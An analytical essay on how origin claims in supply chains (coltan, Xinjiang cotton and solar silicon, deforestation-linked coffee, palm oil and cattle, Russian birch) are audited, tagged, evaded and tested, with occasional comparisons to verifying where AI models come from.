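The Responsible Minerals Initiative runs one of the main programs, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. An independent assessor examines how a smelter manages its purchasing and where it gets its ore. If the smelter meets the program's standard, the program adds it to a list of conforming facilities, which manufacturers compare with the smelters their suppliers have named. About 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such a program.

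The assessor sees the smelter and its paperwork but not the mine. Smelters generally rely on documents to establish where ore came from, and GAO warned in 2016 that these documents can be fraudulent. It also found that the risk of fraud grows when ore goes through several stages of processing. Smelters often combine ore from many sources, and once they have processed it, its origin is hard to verify.

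Even what the auditors learn about origin may not reach the manufacturer. Smelters treat their sources as a trade secret, so some programs tell manufacturers only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries. Others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. If the list includes Rwanda, Bolivia and Indonesia, a manufacturer can't tell which of them its own tin came from. The OECD's guidance recommends that manufacturers contact smelters directly, but people GAO interviewed said most companies don't.

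Some smelters have also left the programs, arguing that they don't need an audit because many of their direct customers aren't subject to the SEC rule. One person told GAO that manufacturers may also be putting less pressure on smelters to take part. Some manufacturers still insist that smelters participate, and one reported removing every nonconforming smelter from its supply chain.

A chokepoint check for AI could focus on the large cloud companies that host models for many deployers. A host would normally know which model it was running for which customer, so its records could be much more specific than a smelter's. But an audit of hosts would miss open-weight models that deployers download and run on their own computers.

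### Bagging and tagging at the mine

The industry tags bags of ore to cover the part of the supply chain that smelter auditors don't see. The best-known tagging scheme is ITSCI, an industry program for tin, tantalum and tungsten in Central Africa. Inspectors first visit a mine and check that armed groups aren't involved. Workers there then bag the ore, and each bag gets a tag identifying its origin. Documents linked to the tag trace the ore through local traders to the exporter, and the smelter can use them to show an auditor what it bought.

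Everything later depends on the first visit to a mine. Twelve African states have agreed on a system that gives each mine a color status. A "green" mine has no conflict or child labor and may export. A "yellow" mine has lesser violations and may export for six months while it fixes them. A "red" mine may not produce for at least six months. Since 2019, a "blue" status has also let a mine export if the exporter has done and published its own risk assessment. This saves the government a visit, but it means the exporter assesses a mine it wants to buy from.

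Governments have struggled to keep up with inspections. Green status must be renewed every year, and yellow mines need a new inspection within six months. But a Congolese official told GAO that inspectors reached only about two-thirds of the Congo's small-scale mining sites between 2017 and 2021. Many sites are remote and some are dangerous. Another official estimated that the Congo has between 4,000 and 5,000 mines producing the four metals.

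The tag identifies a bag, and nothing physically connects it to the ore inside. Smugglers exploit this. If someone fills a bag with ore from a militia's mine and attaches a tag from a green mine, all the later paperwork looks correct. Several people in the industry told GAO that some companies had lost confidence in their tracing scheme but stayed with it because they had no alternative.

Several companies have tested blockchains, which are shared digital records that are very difficult to alter. A blockchain can stop a trader from changing a bag's recorded origin along the route, but it can't detect a lie in the first entry.

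A digital signature could protect a model file against substitution better than a paper tag protects a bag of ore. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so changing even one weight makes it invalid, which a computer can detect. But a developer could still fine-tune another company's open-weight model a little and sign the result as its own work, much like putting a green mine's tag on ore from somewhere else. Someone would have to verify the developer's claim about the model's origin when the file was first signed.

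### Audits of company reports, and of factories

The independent audits under the SEC rule cover only how a manufacturer investigated the source of its metals. A company that could not determine where its tin came from could still receive a clean opinion on its report, as long as it had investigated properly.

Few companies have ever filed one of these audits. There were four in 2014, six in 2015, 19 in 2016, 16 in 2017, and seven each in 2022 and 2023. The decline is unsurprising, since SEC staff now expect an audit only from companies that call a product "DRC conflict free", and hardly any do. One company in the 2022 sample used the label without filing an audit.

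The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Department of Commerce to assess the accuracy of these audits, with a first report due in January 2013. By July 2016 Commerce had assessed none. It had set up a team that March, but its officials told GAO that they lacked the knowledge and skills for the job. The department later reviewed the 19 audits from 2016, then stopped work, saying that the SEC was reconsidering its rule. In February 2026 it reported that it had taken no further action. A government that wanted audits of AI provenance would need staff who could judge their quality, and it would probably have to hire them before the first audits arrived.

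Companies concerned about forced labor often use a different kind of inspection, the social audit. An inspector visits a factory, checks wage and working-time records, looks around and interviews some of the workers. This can reveal locked fire exits or unpaid overtime, but the inspector sees only one site for a short time and doesn't see work sent to subcontractors elsewhere. Workers whom the state has assigned to the factory may also be afraid to talk openly. Social audits aren't designed to establish where a factory's cotton grew, so a good report on a sewing factory doesn't show CBP whether a shipment it has detained contains Xinjiang cotton.

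### The case for the audits

The mineral programs are meant to give buyers "reasonable assurance" that a smelter's metal didn't benefit armed groups, a more modest goal than identifying the mine. The people who run and use the programs don't claim that they can trace every gram of metal. Industry representatives and other experts told GAO that the SEC rule had encouraged companies to track their minerals' chain of custody, and had given them a reason to demand better behavior from suppliers and consider dropping those that refuse. This pressure can work without perfect tracing.

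They can also point to the problems the schemes uncover. One organization that supports tracing in the Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year, including bribes, breaches of chain-of-custody procedures and interference by armed groups. It considered 159 highly serious. In one case, a militia had reportedly fired shots around a mine, burned a mining police officer's house and kidnapped his family. Without the scheme, a smelter on another continent might never have heard about the attack.

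This is a fair defense, although a count of incidents doesn't show how many the monitors missed. The programs also sometimes depend on outsiders for important information. In May 2024 an industry association cited a report by United Nations investigators when it warned the smelters in its audit program that armed groups might be interfering with minerals from the Congo and Rwanda.

The audits therefore seem useful for managing risk and for helping honest companies choose between suppliers. They are much less suited to enforcing a ban, because a customs officer has to decide whether to admit a particular shipment, and "reasonable assurance" about a smelter would not establish what was in the container.

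### Trial inspections for the deforestation rules

The deforestation regulation hasn't taken effect yet, so European authorities have only practiced making that kind of decision, in trial inspections mostly with volunteers.

In one exercise to prepare for the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), Belgian and French officials used real data to examine a Belgian coffee company's due diligence system and four of its shipments. The European Forest Institute, an international research organization, helped organize the exercise and describes it in *Due Diligence in practice*. Its report on the results, *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025), presents the observations as examples of good or emerging practice in the specific cases examined. Because the exercise involved only one company, it couldn't measure how many coffee importers are ready.

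Dutch inspectors carried out trial inspections at 20 companies, and only 12 managed to submit the due diligence paperwork, according to Interu's *EUDR enforcement is here*. All 20 knew about the assessment in advance, so surprise inspections of ordinary importers might well have gone worse. Interu sells compliance services and has an interest in making the rules sound daunting, but it attributes the results to a senior inspector at the Dutch authority. The authority has also hired ten new inspectors and given more than 200 presentations to explain what it expects.

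Germany's Thünen Institute has also run a trial. Sourcemap's *How Rigorous will EUDR Enforcement Be* (2026), from another company that sells tracing tools, concludes from the German and Dutch work that companies struggle most to map their sources and build a systematic, evidence-based due diligence process. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) recommends that importers use the trial reports as a guide to the documents inspectors are likely to request.

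In these inspections, unlike in a smelter audit, officials judge a specific shipment. They see the company's risk assessment, supplier records and plot coordinates, but they don't see the farm or whether the beans in the warehouse came from it. A trader could give the coordinates of a legal plantation for coffee grown on cleared forest next door.

Spanish officials ran a similar exercise with two palm oil companies, using shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia, according to the European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the palm oil sector*. One lesson was that certification by a private sustainability scheme can help with due diligence but can't replace it. ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, likewise finds in *Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) that such schemes have limitations as support for compliance. For example, a certificate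 based on mass balance doesn't show where the palm oil in a given tank came from.

Indonesia's restrictions on sharing map data also complicated the Spanish exercise. Even an importer willing to disclose everything can be unable to get the coordinates, because another government controls them. AI importers could face the same problem if a developer's government restricted what the developer could reveal about how it trained a model.

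The European Forest Institute's lessons from the palm oil exercise include a plausibility test that compares the area of the plots with the volume of the shipment. If a company says that 1,000 tonnes of palm fruit came from a 10-hectare plot in one year, some of it must have come from elsewhere, because no plantation is that productive. An inspector can do this check at a desk, without visiting the farm or trusting the supplier.

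An AI regulator could try something similar. Training a large model from scratch takes enormous computing power, which leaves invoices and electricity bills. If a small company claimed to have trained such a model itself but had never bought or rented enough computing power, the regulator would have good reason to suspect it had started from someone else's weights. The check wouldn't reveal whose weights they were, and it would be less useful against a large company that had plenty of chips for other purposes.

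## Evasion through third countries: customs records and field investigations

When a law keeps out material from one place, traders can profit by sending it through another. Some lie about its origin, as smugglers do when they pass off Congolese ore as Rwandan. But an importer can truthfully declare a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton as Vietnamese, because it was made there. Customs records show the declared origin, so on their own they reveal little about either practice. Most of the evidence about the Congolese ore comes from investigators who talked to the smugglers.

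### Congolese coltan with Rwandan papers

Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of phones, laptops and cars. The mines around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, took the main roads around the town in late 2023 and the mines in April 2024. ITSCI, the industry's tagging scheme, suspended its work in the area in December 2023 and May 2024, which made the ore ineligible for trade.

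Mining continued anyway. The fullest account of where the ore went is *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), which the campaign group Global Witness published in June after a year of work. The group's researchers interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers, and compared customs and trade records from several sources. They estimated that over 2,000 tonnes of coltan had been smuggled and found that most of Rubaya's output had gone to Rwanda.

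M23's appointed governor, Erasto Bahati, chooses which traders may buy coltan. One source told Global Witness that traders pay $4 per kilo to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, and must show a receipt for the M23 payment at roadblocks and at the border. According to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*, M23 officials told visiting reporters that the tax was 15% of the coltan's value. UN experts estimated that M23 was making about $800,000 a month from the tax.

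Smugglers used to cross the border mostly at lightly guarded points. After M23 captured the border city of Goma in January 2025, they began using the main crossings. A United Nations panel of experts monitoring the conflict (2025) found that they usually crossed at night to avoid detection. Global Witness says that much of the ore now crosses in plain sight of Rwandan officials, and that its researchers watched officials record coltan arriving from Congo.

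The amount that has crossed is uncertain. In the last week of March 2025, nine trucks and three smaller vehicles carried Rubaya minerals into Rwanda. The UN experts assumed 20 tons for each truck and 5 for each smaller vehicle, which makes 195 tons, but nobody weighed the loads. For 2024, Global Witness cites a UN estimate of over 120 tonnes a month between May and October, which would come to more than 720 tonnes over the six months. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025), drawing on the same round of UN reporting, gives a total of at least 150 tonnes for the year. The lower figure may include only what the experts could document, but neither account explains the difference.

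Global Witness also says that at least 1,400 tonnes crossed the border in the first year after M23 took the mines. That is close to 120 tonnes a month for twelve months, so the figure probably depends on the same monthly estimate, which ITSCI considers questionable. The evidence for the smuggling is stronger than the evidence for its volume. Amnesty International also concluded, in an investigation published on allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), that M23 had trafficked coltan and gold to Rwanda.

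### How the smuggled ore gets its tags

Rwandan law requires exporters to have their minerals traced, and mining board officials are supposed to attach the tags. Four traders who sell Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that the ore gets ITSCI tags anyway. One said the exporter's staff attach them in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he phones the mining authorities and they bring as many tags as he needs. A third said he picks up his tags at Kibumba, a Congolese border town, so the ore already has Rwandan papers for the drive to Kigali.

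Exporters then mix the smuggled ore with Rwandan ore. The UN experts described the same practice with minerals that M23 had looted. Its fighters took more than 500 tons of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from exporters' warehouses in Congo, and videos show them pulling off the tags. ITSCI cancelled those tags at once so that nobody could reuse them, but someone in Rwanda could still put new tags on the ore.

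Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness says at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Four traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to Kanzamin, one of the largest exporters. A Kanzamin employee confirmed this and said the company had a small laboratory in Rubaya for measuring the ore's tantalum content. Kanzamin did not reply to Global Witness.

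The case against Sunrise Metal Company relies heavily on a researcher who posed as a trader from Rubaya. The company offered to buy the coltan and help get it across the border. The offer is good evidence that the company was willing to buy smuggled ore, and suggests it had done so before, but it doesn't identify an actual purchase. The UN experts and a trader who spoke to Global Witness separately reported that a third exporter, Boss Mining Solution, had bought smuggled ore. Novacore, which buys nearly all of that company's coltan, replied that it had visited Kigali and found no anomalies in the export volumes.

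### What happened when ITSCI suspended exporters

ITSCI has suspended six Rwandan exporters, so they can no longer sell ore with its tags. In March 2025 it suspended African Panther Resources, whose main customer was Traxys, a large commodity trader based in Luxembourg. About three weeks later Traxys started buying from Rani Mining, which had never exported coltan from Rwanda. In May it also started buying from Hillside Mining, which had made its first shipment less than two months earlier. Hillside exported 108 tonnes by September, making it the country's third-largest coltan exporter in that period.

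Traxys says it signed both contracts before the suspension, traced the ore to specific mines in Rwanda, and stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025. ITSCI lifted African Panther's suspension after three months and did not tell Global Witness why.

Sunrise stopped exporting when ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At the same time, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. The two companies give the same address in their corporate documents. The new company got its tags from Better Mining, a rival scheme to ITSCI, which also works with two exporters that ITSCI suspended later that year. Better Mining denies tagging any ore linked to the conflict and has asked Global Witness for more detailed evidence.

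Having two schemes in one country seems here to have mostly given suspended exporters an alternative, and private certifiers of AI models could create the same problem. Two schemes could raise standards if they competed to be trusted, but they also make tags harder to control, because a mine with two sets of tags can declare its full output to each scheme. In a statement on Rwanda's mineral trade, ITSCI (2026) reports that it stopped giving tags to several mining companies in 2025 because they were using more than one scheme without adequate controls.

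### Why the smelter audits missed it

Eight smelters processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between 2023 and September 2025: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. All eight passed Responsible Minerals Initiative audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes that at least four probably processed coltan from Rubaya.

Auditors are supposed to check whether a mine could really have produced the ore that a smelter bought, but they usually can't see what other smelters bought from the same mine. Suppose a mine can produce 20 tonnes a year, and its owner adds smuggled ore and sells 10 tonnes to each of five smelters. Each auditor sees a mine selling half of what it can produce, and nobody compares the total of 50 tonnes with the mine's capacity.

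The Responsible Minerals Initiative rejects the claim that its audits can't ensure that smelters are free of conflict minerals. It says ore can be stored for a long time, in at least one case more than a year, so an audit may not yet have covered shipments from 2024 or 2025. That is a reasonable objection to matching a shipment with a particular audit, but it doesn't solve the problem of the five smelters.

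Buyers also treat the audits as proof of more than they cover. Samsung cited an audit when it said it had no concerns about one of the Chinese smelters, but ITSCI (2026), responding to the investigation, points out that the smelter audits do not certify minerals as conflict-free. Apple has stopped relying on them for this region. It told Global Witness that it had instructed suppliers to have their smelters stop buying from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that certification schemes could no longer do the necessary checks. Apple didn't explain how it would verify that the smelters had stopped, given that they mix ore from many countries.

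### The dispute over the evidence

ITSCI mainly objects that Global Witness hasn't linked any specific shipment to the financing of armed groups. ITSCI says it hands out tags every two weeks, in quantities based on what each mine could plausibly produce. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible production or misused tags, and classed 44 of them as high risk. It also objects to the advice that companies should stop buying Rwandan coltan unless they have checked its origin directly. ITSCI argues that Rwanda does mine coltan and that a boycott would hurt miners who have no connection to M23.

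Nobody has followed a bag from Rubaya to a particular export shipment. Global Witness asked ITSCI for each mine's production and for exporters' purchases from their suppliers, but ITSCI refused, citing confidentiality. Critics therefore can't provide the evidence ITSCI wants without records that ITSCI and its members hold. Several smugglers described the same practice to outsiders, which is about as much as an investigation could be expected to find without those records.

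The Rwandan government denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said that Rwanda has "a regulated and formalized mining sector", according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. The mining board did not answer Global Witness's questions. Rwanda has refused to use a chemical test of ore's origin, questioning the test's reliability, and it opposed a regional inquiry into the smuggling. The region's governments set up the inquiry anyway in August 2025, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025).

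### Checking the story against trade figures

Every export should appear in two countries' records, once when it leaves and again when it arrives. Mirror statistics compare the two. Rwandan coltan also has a third record, the quantity that ITSCI tagged.

| Year | Tagged by ITSCI (tonnes) | Exports recorded by Rwanda's central bank | Imports from Rwanda recorded by other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
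| 2023 | 2,021 | 2,070 | China alone: 1,571 |
| 2024 | 2,354 | 2,384 | Over 2,900 |
| 2025 | 2,038 | 2,743 | 3,264 |

The central bank figures are the ones Global Witness reports. ITSCI, citing the same bank, says exports rose by only 212 tonnes in 2025, which would put that year's total at about 2,600 tonnes. One of them may have used revised data.

In 2024 ITSCI tagged nearly all the coltan that Rwanda officially exported. If any smuggled coltan was in those exports, most of it must have had ITSCI tags. This inference supports the smugglers' accounts without relying on them.

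ITSCI has a better defense for 2025. Its tagged exports fell by 316 tonnes while Rwanda's total exports rose, so the growth came from outside its scheme. But the drop in tagged exports doesn't show that the remaining tagged ore was clean, because a mine could have tagged less of its own ore and more of someone else's.

Other countries recorded importing over 500 tonnes more coltan from Rwanda than Rwanda recorded exporting, in both 2024 and 2025. Global Witness suggests that people may have smuggled some coltan out of Rwanda, which charges a 5% tax on mineral exports. The gap could also arise because some shipments leave in one year and arrive in the next, or because Rwanda and the importing countries classify the ore differently.

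Mirror statistics also can't detect the main fraud, which is falsely declaring where goods come from. If an exporter declares Congolese coltan as Rwandan, the Chinese buyer will normally declare it as Rwandan too, and the two countries' records will match. Comparing them reveals only goods that one side failed to declare or described differently.

Comparing exports with production is more useful. The Rwanda Development Board puts the country's production of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The UN experts found that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records all contradicted that figure. According to ITSCI's trade statement, the central bank recorded 13,295 tonnes of exports in 2025, so Rwanda seems to have exported far more than it produced, even by the disputed figure. Some of the difference could be legally imported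 ore, and the production figure may be for an earlier year. Production data for each mine would help explain the difference, but Rwanda doesn't publish any.

### Xinjiang cotton and silicon through other countries

Material from Xinjiang can reach the United States through ordinary trade, inside goods finished in other countries. Spinning mills elsewhere in China buy Xinjiang cotton, blend it with other cotton and sell the yarn or fabric abroad, where a factory in Vietnam, for example, makes it into shirts. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, goes through more stages. Separate factories melt it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. The last two stages may take place in Malaysia even when the silicon comes from Xinjiang.

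The UFLPA still covers these shirts and panels, but CBP can't find them by looking for goods from China. It has to suspect that a Malaysian panel contains Xinjiang silicon, and its detention records show how often it has done so.

CBP stopped shipments worth $3.94 billion between June 2022, when the law took effect, and early 2026, according to Groom's (2026) analysis of new agency data for Reuters. Shipments under the customs code for semiconductor devices, which includes solar cells and panels, accounted for $3.26 billion, or 82%. Most of the solar shipments came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which had been the main suppliers of panels to the United States.

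The dollar figures exaggerate the importance of solar compared with clothing, because a container of panels can be worth much more than a container of cheap shirts. They also don't measure evasion. CBP later released more than 79% of the solar and other semiconductor goods by value, about $2.5 billion. Many of the importers had presumably shown that the silicon came from somewhere else. Some may have used false documents, but the detention figures can't show how many.

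The value of stopped shipments fell almost 90%, from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025. The hopeful explanation is that the law worked and there was less to stop. Solar companies had three years to find polysilicon from outside Xinjiang and learn which documents CBP wanted, and the high release rate suggests that many did.

CBP may also have been checking shipments less closely. Groom notes that enforcement has fallen since President Trump took office in January 2025, although the Department of Homeland Security said that August that it would target more goods, including steel and copper. A third explanation is that importers may have been bringing in fewer of the panels that CBP used to stop. In 2025 the United States imposed heavy anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar cells and panels from Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Cambodia, which gave importers a strong reason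 to buy elsewhere.

All three explanations could be true at once. Solar made up so much of the earlier total that a change there could account for most of the fall. But evasion seems unlikely to have fallen by 90% in a single year, so less enforcement and a change in suppliers probably explain a good part of the fall. To tell the explanations apart, CBP would need to publish how many shipments it examined from each country, and preferably test some at random. In January 2026 CBP also changed how it counts shipments, so figures from before and after may not be comparable.

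Solar companies have more recently started making cells in Ethiopia. A factory there can be genuine, with its own workers and machines, and still use wafers made from Xinjiang silicon. An inspector who visited would correctly conclude that the cells were made in Ethiopia, but to apply the UFLPA, CBP would have to trace the wafers back through at least two more factories, probably in China.

### Cattle and palm oil

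In Brazil, one rancher often breeds a calf, another raises it, and a third fattens it for a few months before selling it to a slaughterhouse. Large slaughterhouses commonly check the last ranch against satellite maps of deforestation and the government's list of embargoed land. An animal born on illegally cleared land can pass that check if its last ranch was legal. The trade calls this cattle laundering, although the last rancher may not know where the animal was born.

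Ranchers need a transit permit to move cattle, mainly so that officials can control disease. The permit names the origin and destination ranches, so a chain of permits could in principle lead back to the first ranch. But permits usually cover a group of animals, so if a rancher receives 100 calves from each of five breeders and later sells 80 steers, the permits don't show which breeders those 80 came from. At best, the slaughterhouse can identify a set of possible birthplaces, and it often can't see the earlier permits.

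Some ranchers falsify the paperwork instead of moving cattle through a legal ranch. Someone who owns both a legal ranch and an embargoed one can raise cattle on the embargoed land and register them at the legal ranch. The cattle may go straight from the cleared forest to the slaughterhouse with permits that show them leaving the legal ranch. Officials can look for ranches that sell more cattle than their pasture could feed, a check similar to comparing area with volume for palm oil, but a rancher with a large, half-empty legal property could pass it.

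The EU Deforestation Regulation requires beef importers to give the location of every establishment where the cattle were kept, so they need records from the breeder as well as from the last ranch. Tagging each animal at birth would make the rule much easier to apply, because each one would have its own history. A dishonest breeder could still put a legal ranch's tag on a calf from cleared land.

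Palm oil gets mixed earlier. The fruit spoils quickly, so growers have to get it to a mill within a day or two of harvest. Small farmers often sell to a local dealer, who collects fruit from many plots and delivers it in one truck. The mill presses it all together, and a refinery then mixes oil from many mills. If the dealer doesn't write down whose fruit is in the truck, no later company can work it out from the oil.

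A dealer can also record fruit from an illegal plot under the name of a farmer with legal land. The farmer's recorded harvest will be larger than the real one, but still plausible if the farm had a poor year. Because the fruit spoils quickly, a mill can only buy from the surrounding area, so investigators know roughly where to look for new clearing. They can establish that a mill is surrounded by legal plantations or close to recently cleared forest, but not which plot supplied a given truck.

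### Estimating rerouting from trade data

Economists and customs agencies also look for matching surges in a third country's imports and exports. Suppose the United States raises its tariff on Chinese bicycles. Over the next year, U.S. bicycle imports from China fall, Vietnam's bicycle imports from China rise by $60 million, and Vietnam's bicycle exports to the United States rise by $70 million. An analyst might conclude that traders had sent as much as $60 million of Chinese bicycles through Vietnam.

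Customs records for individual companies could lead to a very different answer. They might show that one Vietnamese firm imported all the Chinese bicycles and sold them in local shops, while another built the ones that went to America, in which case no bicycle was rerouted. Or they might show that the same firm imported Chinese bicycles in March and exported the same number in April at almost the same price, which would be much better evidence of transshipment.

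These records can also miss fraud. An evader can import through one company and export through another. The sudden appearance of Better Off Equipment & Solutions suggests that a coltan dealer might do this. Goods can also enter and leave under different customs codes, such as bicycles imported as "metal parts" and exported as bicycles. Estimates from company records may therefore be too low, while estimates based on whole product categories tend to be too high.

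The White House estimated in August 2026 that at least $34.2 billion in goods is rerouted into the United States each year, while Exiger, a supply-chain data company, puts the figure at $75 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how analysts treat factories that assemble imported parts.

A company that moves production abroad can leave almost the same trade figures as a smuggler. If a Chinese bicycle maker opens an assembly plant in Vietnam and keeps buying its frames and gears from China, China sells less to the United States and more to Vietnam, and Vietnam sells more to the United States. A trader who only relabels Chinese bicycles in Vietnam causes the same three changes. Detailed customs codes can help distinguish the two cases when parts and finished goods have different codes, but broader codes can mislead. Solar cells and finished panels, for example, share a four-digit heading,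 so at that level a Malaysian factory that assembles panels from Chinese cells appears to be importing and re-exporting the same product.

Under customs law, the difference between real production in a third country and evasion is whether the work there was a substantial transformation, meaning that it turned the material into a new article. Trade figures don't describe the work, but they offer some clues. A real factory imports machines before it exports anything, and it usually sells its products for noticeably more than the parts cost. It also pays wages and uses a lot of electricity, which an investigator can check locally. A sudden jump in exports from an unknown company is a good reason to visit, but it isn't proof of evasion, because legitimate new factories show the same jump in their first year.

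## Laboratory and satellite tests of where goods come from

Cotton plants make their fibers from local water and air, and much of the fibers' chemical makeup survives spinning and sewing. A laboratory can therefore sometimes test a shirt to check the origin stated in its documents, which comparing trade figures cannot do. Timber and ore also carry traces of where they came from, and satellite images can show whether a farm's land was forested in 2020.

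### How rain and soil mark a plant

Most chemical elements come in several versions, called isotopes, which behave almost identically but differ slightly in weight. Stable isotopes don't decay, so their proportions in a plank stay the same for years. Water that contains heavier hydrogen or oxygen tends to fall as rain first, so rain contains less of these heavier isotopes as clouds move inland or toward the poles. Plants take up this water and build its hydrogen and oxygen into their tissue. Their mix of carbon isotopes depends partly on growing conditions such as drought.

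Trace elements such as strontium, zinc and nickel come from the soil. Many of them vary over shorter distances than rainfall does, which can help tell apart places with similar climates.

These measurements are useful only if the laboratory has samples of known origin to compare them with. The nonprofit World Forest ID (2024) trains collectors to take wood from living trees and record each tree's location in an app, which also tracks the sample to the laboratory. The reference samples need their own chain of custody because a mislabeled one would distort every later comparison that uses it.

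After Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments restricted Russian timber, Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues assembled a library of tree samples from Eastern Europe (*A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, 2024). Collectors sampled three trees of a species within a 50-kilometer area, then moved 100 to 250 kilometers and sampled three more. They sampled 3,867 trees in 11 countries, not including Russia. The researchers analyzed 905 of the samples, all birch, beech, pine or oak, and added 24 samples of Russian birch from earlier projects.

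### Matching a sample to the library

No reference library includes trees from every location, so Mortier and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the characteristics of wood from each point on a map, based on the nearest reference trees. The model also estimates the uncertainty at each point, which grows with distance from those trees.

Suppose an importer declares that a birch panel came from Latvia. The laboratory takes 20 measurements of the panel and compares them with the expected values at each point in Latvia. For a point *x*, the mismatch is

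S(x) = Σ (yⱼ − μⱼ(x))² / σⱼ²(x),

where yⱼ is a measured value, μⱼ(x) is the value the model expects there, and σⱼ(x) is its uncertainty. A wide gap counts for less where the model is unsure. If the panel really came from that point, the sum would exceed about 31 only 5% of the time. The test rejects the importer's claim only if the sum is above that cutoff everywhere in Latvia.

In trials on birch from the library, the test rejected about 40% of false claims about the country of origin and wrongly rejected about 5% of true ones. It did well when the real and declared countries were far apart, such as when Russian wood was labeled Slovak. It did badly when they were neighbors, such as Ukraine and Romania. It was also less reliable for Hungary, which had only ten birch samples in the library.

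Even a 5% false-alarm rate matters if most importers are honest. If 100 of 1,000 shipments had false papers, the test would catch about 40 of them but also flag about 45 of the 900 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged shipments would be honest. A customs agency could reasonably demand more evidence after such a result, but should hesitate to seize goods because of it alone.

Laboratory tests can also estimate where a sample came from without starting from the importer's claim. Estimates by Mortier and colleagues were off by 180 to 230 kilometers on average, depending on the type of tree. For birch, the area with an estimated 95% chance of containing the true origin typically covered about 333,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Finland.

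### Cotton from Xinjiang

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used isotope tests on clothing and shoes, and Reuters (2023) obtained 86 of the results. Thirteen, or 15%, were "consistent" with Xinjiang cotton. Ten of the 13 came from the last batch, which covered 37 garments and dated from May 2023, leaving three positives out of 49 in the two earlier batches. CBP didn't explain how it chose the garments, but it says it concentrates on high-risk goods, so the 15% can't be read as the share of all imported clothing that contains Xinjiang cotton.

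A result "consistent" with Xinjiang cotton also doesn't identify the source, because other dry inland regions may produce similar cotton. If the test had the same 5% false-alarm rate as the timber test, about four of the 86 garments would have tested positive by chance. The remaining nine or so would still be a problem under a law that allows no Xinjiang cotton.

Private testers found a similar share. Applied DNA Sciences and the laboratory Stratum Reservoir found evidence of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of samples, according to their *CertainT Market Insight 2023-2024 Report*. They tested 822 products between February 2023 and March 2024, according to Schenkman, in *Cotton traced to Xinjiang, China, present in over 800 products*. Of the products that tested positive and claimed a single origin, 57% had labels saying their cotton was purely American.

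The company was selling such tests at the time, so it had an interest in finding a problem. It stopped accepting samples for isotope testing in March 2025. Some of the products were sold outside the United States, where the American ban doesn't apply, so the 19% doesn't measure how often importers break the law. But the false "American cotton" labels are hard to explain innocently unless the test was wrong.

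Journalists can commission these tests too. For Bloomberg's *Shein Cotton Clothes Tied To Xinjiang* (2022), reporters ordered two batches of clothes from the online retailer Shein and sent them to Agroisolab, a German laboratory that also analyzed the Eastern European timber. The laboratory linked the clothes to Xinjiang without access to Shein's records. Shein has since appeared among the clients of Oritain, a New Zealand company that tests cotton for retailers and for CBP.

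Blending causes the most trouble. If a mill mixes cotton from two regions, the yarn's isotope values are roughly the average of theirs, which may match a third region that supplied none of the cotton. If only 5% of the cotton comes from Xinjiang, the average barely changes, but the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act still covers a shirt made from it. Fashion Dive reports that 66% of the Xinjiang-positive samples in the Applied DNA study were blends, often with Brazilian or American cotton. That breakdown is probably less certain than the 19% figure, because different mixtures can give the same average.

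### Birch from Russia

The EU has banned imports of Russian wood since July 2022. World Forest ID later tested birch products on sale in Britain and found that many didn't match their declared origin. Timber Industry News' *Up to 50 percent of imported European timber may actually come from* (2025) gives mismatch rates of 50% for products declared as Polish, 33% for Ukrainian, 30% for Estonian and 27% for Latvian. Wood Central's *Smuggled Russian Timber Found in UK Homes Despite Sanctions* puts the overall rate at 46%. These figures are consistent only if most of the tested products were declared as Polish, or if the two articles describe different groups of products.

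The study was limited, so the differences between countries may not mean much. The library that Mortier and colleagues described in 2024 had no Polish trees, so the Polish result presumably relies on samples collected since then. A mismatch shows that the declared origin is probably wrong, but linking the wood to Russia or Belarus requires a further comparison. The finding fits with Earthsight's undercover investigation, in which plywood suppliers in China, Kazakhstan and Turkey claimed to be laundering Russian wood.

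Some of the products had certificates from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private timber certifier. FSC (2025) accepted that the tests revealed "troubling evidence" of false harvest locations, but said it couldn't easily investigate because World Forest ID had not identified the companies.

FSC had meanwhile checked the paperwork, collecting records of 3,436 transactions from 665 companies that traded birch panels in 2023, according to its *Preliminary Results of the Eurasia Birch Wood Panel Investigation* (2025). FSC's *Results of the Eurasia Birch Wood Panel Investigation* reports that neither this check nor a separate one on plywood found evidence that certified companies had bought from Russian firms after FSC left Russia in April 2022. But some companies had falsified documents, and others had given up their certificates after the investigation began, possibly to avoid handing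 over their records. FSC blocked eight companies after the plywood check.

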